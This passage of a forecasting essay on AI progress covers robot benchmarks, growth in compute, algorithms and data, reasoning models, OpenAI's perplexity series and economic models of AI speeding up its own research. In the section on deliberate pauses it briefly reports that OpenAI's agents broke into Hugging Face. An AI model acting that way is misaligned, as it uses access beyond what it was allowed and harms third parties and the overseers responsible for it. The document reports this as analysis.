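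These scores still overstate what a robot could do in a real house. Entrants get 200 demonstrations of every task they will face, so the test requires much less generalisation than working in a stranger's kitchen. Simulated arms also don't sag, and simulated cameras don't slip out of alignment. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* allows a rough comparison because it reports tests of related systems in simulation and on real robots. The complete system finished a self-reported 45.4% of attempts at the simulated housework. On real robots, the basic model succeeded in 57.9% of 240 trials, but these covered 12 much shorter tabletop tasks. π0.5 succeeded in only 26.7% of trials on the same tabletop tasks, although it had succeeded consistently in three homes a year earlier.

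In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes chose their own tasks and compared general-purpose models in pairs on real robots, in more than 600 trials. Because nobody fixes the tasks in advance, developers can't train for them. However, the comparisons only rank the models against each other, so even the top-ranked model may be far too unreliable to run unsupervised.

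### Robots in paid work

Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. Most of these robots carry shelves or parcels across floors laid out for them, so they depend little on recent AI progress. Humanoid robots are a better test of that progress, because their makers promise they will do many jobs in places built for people.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that Chinese shipments of humanoids will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. AP's *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that two Chinese companies each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025. Not every robot shipped fills a job, since laboratories and entertainers buy them too.

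City News Service also gives unusually detailed figures for one factory, where about a dozen humanoids load parts for wheel bearings. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year they handled some 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours of running time. These figures are consistent only if the 1,000 hours is the total for all the robots, or around 80 hours each. One worker at 15 seconds per part could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours.

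At a 98% success rate, a robot that loads a part every 40 seconds still fails about every half hour. The factory's robots also needed some 15,000 rounds of practice to learn to grip the parts steadily, and City News Service expects wiring, welding and painting to remain out of reach for at least eight years. That forecast could easily be wrong, but the buyers seem cautious too. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports a plan for 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, starting with box handling.

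### Touch and the data gap

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people rely on to notice a slipping glass or find a coin in a pocket. Most robots learn from video and joint positions, which contain almost no information about touch. Brooks thinks no amount of such data can teach a robot skills that depend on touch.

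*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose AI models controlled a pair of real robot arms to stack bowls. The models could lift a bowl only by pinching its thin rim, and the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught the rim or closed on nothing. Weaker models often concluded that they had missed and let go of bowls they were already holding. The five stronger models lifted the bowl slightly and looked, and each completed the task in at least 70% of trials.

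A robot can therefore use sight in place of touch, though it needs an extra movement to do so. This would work poorly for a task like threading a cable behind an engine, where the hands are out of view. Figure has since added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms. The change supports part of Brooks's argument but weakens his conclusion, because Figure can now record some of the data he says is missing.

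Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated the same year that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a large language model. Robots have no comparable supply of data. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total 81 days. Goldberg suggested using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them gather data at work. If all 62,500 of the humanoids that City News Service expects in 2026 worked eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of experience in about five years. Much of it would be very repetitive, though, and most humanoids probably work far less than eight hours a day at present.

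Recent results suggest that robots may not need so much robot data. Entrants to the BEHAVIOR Challenge had 200 demonstrations per task in both years, so the rise in scores on a given task came mostly from something other than more demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to longer training. He and colleagues did considerably better by starting from Cosmos 3, a video-generating model with large-scale pretraining, and training it to predict both the robot's actions and what the cameras would see next. Figure's human data is further evidence that robots may need less robot data. These systems already get much of their knowledge of how objects behave from pictures and video, whereas Goldberg's comparison treats robots as if they had to learn everything from robots.

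### Whether the forecast needs robots

Progress in general-purpose AI may itself lead to capable robots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave GPT-6 Astra control of simulated robot arms without training it for the task. The model used camera images to choose where each gripper should go next. It completed 22.5% of 2,100 trials on the benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026). The best of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard completed 19.3%. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same controls as GPT-6 Astra.

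Astra was good at tasks that depend on understanding and poor at those that need precision, nearly the reverse of a typical robot. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits to make the largest number, a task on which no specialised model exceeded 5%. It succeeded 4% of the time on tasks that need precision, and it built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on real robot arms, it damaged the equipment.

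Combining the two kinds of system looks promising. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each and reported that Astra alone succeeded 26% of the time, while a hybrid that included it succeeded 48% of the time. Larchenko and colleagues used Astra for 14 of their 100 household tasks and scored 0.639 on them, compared with 0.108 for their own model. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the difference is little evidence of how it would do on the other 86.

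Leet and colleagues measured how fast general models are improving on real hardware. They ran nine models on six tasks, with 20 trials per task for each configuration. The best models averaged 45 to 48%, nearly all of it for partial progress, since models rarely finished a task within the 40-action limit. Record scores doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate is based on only four months of data, and it can't continue for long because a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum. But models not built for robotics went from nearly useless to mediocre within a few releases, and language models improved very quickly after a similar stage.

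Speed is a larger obstacle for now. In a test cited by He and colleagues, Astra completed 37 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, with one attempt at each. It took more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation, while people take about six. Cheaper and faster models would shrink that gap. In tests by Leet and colleagues, the fastest rate of work rose more than fourfold in four months.

If AI transforms the world by speeding up science, people can make up for weak robots, since laboratories already have millions of trained workers. Transforming it by automating ordinary jobs would demand much more of robots. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoid robots to grow 3.5-fold in 2026. If they kept growing at that rate each year, factories would have delivered about 13 million by the end of 2030, compared with about 3.6 billion human workers worldwide. Even if each robot worked at human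 speed for two or three shifts a day, together they would do only about 1% of the world's work.

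## Whether the inputs behind the trend can keep growing

All the dates calculated so far assume premise 4, that AI will keep improving at about its recent rate. AI has improved because developers have trained models with more computing power, found more efficient algorithms, prepared better data, and let finished models do more computation on each question. Some of these inputs can probably grow for years, but part of their recent growth came from steps that developers can't repeat cheaply.

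### How fast the inputs have grown

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the growth comes from larger budgets. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, and these rates multiply to about fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if the trend continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they use now.

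Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. The trend is less certain after early 2025, because companies have since published little about their largest models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a gain of about 3 times a year, based on the cost of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI. It tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability, and finds that this minimum halved about every two months.

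The highest figure measures how fast developers can catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. For example, a small model can learn from a larger model's answers, so it can match the larger model with much less training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* adds that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or have seen more of the questions. The commenter also thinks a rate of 3 times a year is too low for catching up, because studies of the first stage of training leave out gains from later stages.

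The term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

The gains also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small training runs. At 2023 scale, 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, which can process a whole passage at once. Most smaller improvements added less than tenfold in total. A smooth annual rate may therefore hide a few large discoveries, and researchers can't plan when the next one will come.

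### What slower compute growth would do

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Forecasters usually work with the logarithms of these rates, because each tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring a similar improvement.

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3 = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18

If compute growth halves on this scale, the 0.70 becomes 0.35. Compute then grows 2.2 times a year and effective compute 6.7 times. The total falls from 1.18 to 0.83, so progress continues at 70% of its former pace. The loss is smaller if algorithms matter more:

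| Gain from algorithms per year | Effective compute if compute grows 5× | Effective compute if compute grows 2.2× | New pace as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 6.7× | 70% |
| 6× | 30× | 13× | 76% |
| 60× | 300× | 134× | 86% |

At 70% of the pace, a system that was four years away would arrive in about five years and eight months. That delay would move some forecasts out of the five-year window, but progress would continue.

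In the table, algorithms keep improving at the same rate when growth in compute slows, which is probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and if the best ideas help mainly in large models, smaller increases in scale will also reduce the gain from algorithms. If both rates halved on the logarithmic scale, the four years would become eight.

### Money and the supply of chips

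The companies that train the leading models have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the total because they started with a small share of it. Together they had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served other AI companies and uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

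The two companies can't keep growing faster than the industry. If they have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. The industry's growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

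Sustaining growth in computing power by increasing budgets would soon become very expensive. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in computing power would then require spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If chips improve 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output.

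The usual reply is that revenue is growing too. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. But some of the increase was a one-time gain from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. And revenue of tens of billions of dollars is still far too little to pay for a trillion dollars of construction a year, though much of that construction is for other customers.

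Todd also points to the price of compute as a sign of its value. For years the price fell by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by about 30% in four months. Higher prices encourage investors to build more data centres, but in the meantime a research budget buys fewer experiments.

Epoch expects the slowdown within the next few years but sees no reason for AI progress to hit a "wall" in 2029 if it comes. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Limits on spending are therefore more likely to slow the growth of compute late in the decade than to stop AI progress before 2030. Epoch thinks only dramatically faster economic growth could sustain the present growth rate, which might happen if AI transforms the economy first.

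The length of training runs may limit growth in training compute sooner. Epoch AI estimates that leading developers' training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, and that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment because a company that started later could use better chips and methods to overtake the one still training. On current trends, runs will reach nine months in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless companies made up the difference by using more chips at once.

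### Electricity, memory chips and data

The largest AI data centres now use nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build one this large in about two years and that growth appears set to continue through 2030. Electricity is easier to forecast than most inputs because companies must start building now much of what they want to use at the end of 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

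OpenAI also plans to keep growing, at a slightly lower rate. It had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is growth of about threefold a year. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double digits", and Epoch AI notes that 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year. If its chips keep doing about a third more computation per watt each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold.

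AI chips also need large amounts of very fast memory, which only a few companies make, so a memory shortage can delay finished chips. Epoch's dashboard gives no separate date for such a shortage, but its sales figures count finished chips, so their 2.5-fold annual growth already reflects any delays memory has caused. Chip shipments showed no sign of a general standstill in the autumn. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

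Data may run short sooner. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites an Epoch estimate that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under the standard training recipe, the amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so increasing compute fivefold each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a developer that used 30 trillion tokens today would reach 300 trillion in less than three years.

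Developers can work around the limited supply of text by cleaning and reusing what they have, paying experts to write more, or having models generate it. They can also build more training environments, in which a model practises on tasks that a program can check. If better data has driven much of what people call algorithmic progress, a shortage of text has not yet stopped data from improving. But a company can make some large improvements only once, such as replacing careless forum posts with worked proofs by mathematicians, and environments are hard to build for work that no program can check.

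### Gains from reasoning models

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning and then use more compute each time the models answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that further increases in either the reinforcement learning or the compute per answer will be more expensive than the increases so far.

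His argument about training depends on how little compute reinforcement learning used at the start. If it took 0.1% of the compute used to train a model, a company could multiply it by 1,000 and only about double the total training compute. Multiplying it by 1,000 again would raise the new total about 500-fold, which would take nearly four years even if compute kept growing fivefold a year. The early gains therefore looked like a new trend, but they came partly from a scale-up that can't be repeated as quickly.

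Unlike training compute, the compute used to answer questions is something the company pays for on every task. If a model gets better results by reasoning for 100 times as long, the gain may be real, but each question takes 100 times as much chip time.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports part of Ord's account. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. But Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. On this view, once the less expensive gains run out, developers would go back to the older method of scaling up training runs, which costs more but still improves models.

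Another reply is that prices are falling. If better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 3 each year and better chips cut it by a further factor of 1.49, a task that costs 100 times too much to run today would become affordable in about three years. High running costs would then delay the effects of a new ability more than prevent them.

The best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index are still rising by about 14 points a year, with no slowdown so far. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. If the gains from reasoning ran out and progress fell back to that rate, the improvement that now takes two years would take almost five.

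### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its models before reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to judge part of Ord's argument without benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the *perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

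log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

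GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's perplexity measure in 2023. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the score then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. The best models now score below 0.8. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. It expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

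The flat stretch supports Ord, because it suggests that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training. The flat stretch was partly OpenAI's choice. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* explains that OpenAI built GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. The fall in 2026 is evidence against Ord's more pessimistic conclusion, because the older source of progress has started to contribute again. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the work.

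The shape of the series may partly result from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some improvement. Ord himself suspects the shape is an artefact, though TheZvi doubts it. The test also uses little text, and code is only one kind of text.

Perplexity doesn't measure what reasoning adds. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, the score would fall more slowly even if the models kept improving. Scores are hard to compare between companies, too. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and Microsoft already divided text in the same way.

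### Three curves through the same data

The limits on inputs matter because past results alone can't show what kind of curve AI is on. The table shows three invented curves that all pass through METR's estimate of a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026. The first doubles every 3.6 months. On the second, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The third is S-shaped, starting at nearly the same rate as the first but leveling off at 400 hours.

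| Curve | November 2025 | November 2026 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Faster and faster doubling | 6.0 hours | 40 hours | 55,000 hours |
| S-shaped | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 370 hours |

A year ago the curves differed by at most two hours. METR could not have detected that difference, since its interval for a single model has run from 5 to 66 hours. Two years from now the gap would be much larger. With steady doubling, the best systems would succeed at half of the projects that take a person two years. The length of those projects would be more than 27 years on the fastest curve and about nine weeks on the S-shaped one.

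Forecasters who expect the fastest curve usually argue that long tasks use general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that has these skills well enough to work for weeks should also be able to work for months. A commenter on Todd's essay disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who gets good at building features over several weeks isn't necessarily able to lead a large project for years.

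A few unusually good results are weak evidence for any trend. Todd suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have been ahead of the trend partly because Anthropic made an exceptionally large increase in training compute. In that case, some progress came earlier than it otherwise would have, and progress over the next few releases should look slower. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an acceleration in METR's time horizons as well as in its own index, with growth 40% faster from October 2024, but the index has followed a straight line since then.

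The inputs make the S-shaped curve more likely after about 2028 than before. They aren't evidence for a sudden stop, and they provide little evidence about how much AI's help with research might offset a slowdown.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies or governments may also slow progress on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. AP reported in September that the company had again paused training of its latest models, and Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

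None of this lasted long enough to show up in a trend that forecasters measure in years. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. A pause in training also does not affect the construction of chips and data centres. If a company stopped training for six months while its compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would resume with about 1.6 times as much compute and could recover part of the lost time.

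A lasting limit would have a much larger effect. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they can monitor their models better, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first level and no date. California's governor has proposed a cap on self-improving AI, but the cap is not yet law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published two essays calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Yet according to TheZvi, Anthropic's share prospectus says that his call doesn't describe the company's own development or release plans.

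Many forecasts assume no slowdown, so they are higher than the forecaster's overall probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that governments impose a strict limit on AI, and gives transformative AI by 2030 a 10% chance with that limit and a 40% chance without it. The overall probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates because they disagree about politics.

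## How AI could speed up the making of its successors

If growth in spending and chip supply slows, AI can keep improving at its recent pace only if developers get more out of each chip. Premise 5 is that AI will help them do this, through a version of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. The loop could double the pace of progress just once, or it could keep speeding progress up, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. The outcome depends mostly on how fast good ideas run out and how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

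### Steps that stay slow

Researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run experiments, analyse the results and choose what to work on next. A hypothetical 100-day project might include 10 days for ideas, 40 for coding, 30 for waiting on experiments, 10 for analysis and 10 for choosing a direction. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, those 50 days become 5, so the whole project takes 55 days and progress is only 1.8 times as fast.

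Computer designers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the original work by a factor s, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). In the example, p is 0.5, so even instant coding and analysis would only double the pace. If AI did everything instantly except run the experiments, the project would still take 30 days, a 3.3-fold speedup.

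Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. When code becomes easier to produce, they can write more of it, and when thinking becomes easier, they can plan experiments more carefully and run fewer. Economists account for this with a formula in which one input can partly replace another.

### A model of the loop

Most models of the loop adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in general. In a common version for AI,

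growth rate of A = δ × (L^a × K^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software. Doubling A halves the compute needed to reach a given capability.
- L is research labour, and K is the compute available for experiments.
- a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, four times as much labour gives twice as much research effort.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.8, doubling the effort raises output by 74%.
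- β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate, for the same effort.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

When people do all the research, progress stays steady only if companies add staff and chips fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that the number of chips is fixed. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, better software lets the same chips do more AI labour, so L grows in proportion to A. K stays constant, which leaves

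growth rate of A ∝ A^(aλ) × A^(−β) = A^(aλ − β)

If aλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If aλ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

The table shows two invented cases in which a is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, so aλ is 0.4. In both, the first doubling of software after full automation takes six months.

| Doubling of software | Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.2) | Ideas get harder fast (β = 0.6) |
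|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

The second case fades only because the number of chips is fixed. If compute keeps growing, software progress in that case settles at a steady rate, three times what it would be with human researchers if their number grew as fast as compute. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself could make progress several times faster for as long as companies keep buying chips.

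Nobody can measure λ and β directly, but during steady progress their ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The condition for acceleration then becomes a × (λ ÷ β) > 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. With equal weights on labour and compute, the left side is 0.5, half of what acceleration requires.

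Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But they estimated research effort from the number of human researchers, and compute was growing too, so some of the apparent return to labour may have come from running more experiments. They also list fixed compute as a major obstacle.

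However, the formula counts only how much AI labour the chips can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this makes it roughly a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

### Cotra's estimate of the labour AI supplies

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had helped roughly double the pace of Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumed this doubling and inferred from it how much faster researchers must be working. She now works at METR but had no part in that investigation.

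Cotra reasons that overall progress comes from both more training compute and better software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She suggests about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and she gives labour and compute equal weight, so labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the increase in labour today must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

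She defines tenfold uplift as each researcher doing everything ten times faster. A team ten times as large would achieve much less than a team sped up in this way, because people duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one another.

#### From overall progress to software

If compute and software grow at rates c and s on a logarithmic scale, doubling their combined rate through software alone requires software to improve 2 + c ÷ s times as fast as before. With compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold, the required speed-up is about 3.5 times, somewhat above Cotra's range. If software improves sixfold a year, the required speed-up is 2.9 times. The low end of her range makes sense only if the real acceleration was less than twofold or partly had other causes.

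#### The weights on labour and compute

The equal weights matter much more, because the labour required is the software speed-up raised to the power 1 ÷ a:

| Weight on labour | Labour needed for 2× software progress | Labour needed for 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

One way to estimate the weight is from budgets, because a company that spends efficiently will divide its money between inputs roughly in proportion to their weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which points to the top row. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a weight of about 0.55, close to Cotra's.

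A low weight on labour makes the present uplift look larger, but it also means future gains are harder to achieve. The next tenfold rise in labour would speed up software progress 3.2-fold with a weight of 0.5, but only 2.2-fold with a weight of a third. A very large uplift today is therefore not, by itself, a sign that progress will keep accelerating.

#### Using up the easier ideas

Cotra's last step is the least certain. Suppose software used to triple each year and the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If software progress then runs at 2.5 times its old rate, equal weights imply an initial uplift of about sixfold. To sustain that pace, the uplift would have to reach about 14-fold after three months, more than 30-fold after six months and nearly 170-fold after a year.

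Nobody reports an uplift close to 170-fold. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than those figures imply, or AI caused little of the acceleration at first. Cotra allows for the second possibility, since she thinks the pace may have begun to rise for a mix of reasons. Her tenfold estimate is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report, but METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable such self-reports can be.

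### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, approached the same quantity from the opposite direction. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and asked how much more research this would allow if AI helped only with code.

The simplest version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that code and other work count equally toward research output. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers would have moved most of their time to other tasks, so coding must have become about 23 times faster per hour to explain the extra code, and output rises 2.75-fold. If they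 are easy to substitute, researchers would code almost all day, so an hourly speed-up of 4.2 is enough, and output rises 3.07-fold.

By Amdahl's law, if every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of usable code. Researchers who use their time sensibly could not then produce eight times as much code. So either other work is not such a strict bottleneck, or people are writing a lot of code that adds little to research.

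The second explanation is plausible. Kwa mentions his colleagues' web interfaces and diagrams that nobody would have made by hand. AI also tends to write more lines for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2-fold after a correction near the middle of that range and an allowance for AI helping least with the most important code. His own best guess is 2.5-fold, and he says others at METR disagree.

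On Cotra's assumptions, even a 2.8-fold labour uplift is much too small to double overall progress. With equal weights, it makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. If software and compute contributed equally to begin with, overall progress would be about a third faster. Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period and counts only help with coding, so it and the doubling can both be right, but only if AI's help grew a lot between spring and autumn or extends well beyond coding.

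### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Cotra's calculation and the condition aλ > β both rely on the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which more labour always helps, but by less and less. Economists often use a more general formula, the CES function, which adds a number, σ, for how easily one input can replace another. σ is high for bus and train journeys, which are easy to substitute for each other, and low for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are no use without right ones.

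The table shows how much research effort rises when compute is fixed and labour and compute have equal weights:

| Increase in labour | Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |

In the first column, effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a company runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whenever σ is below 1, software progress on fixed compute can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. When σ is above 1, compute stops being a bottleneck in the long run, and the condition for an explosion relaxes from aλ > β to λ > β.

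#### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

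But models also grew, so testing an idea at full size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its total research compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

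The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). Whether that share changed over time matters more than its level. If companies used a growing share of their compute for experiments, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

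#### Getting more from each experiment

The dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn from small models. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Human researchers already use small tests this way. AI systems that did it better would get more useful experiments from the same chips. That is not possible in Whitfill and Wu's model if the advantage of small tests stays fixed.

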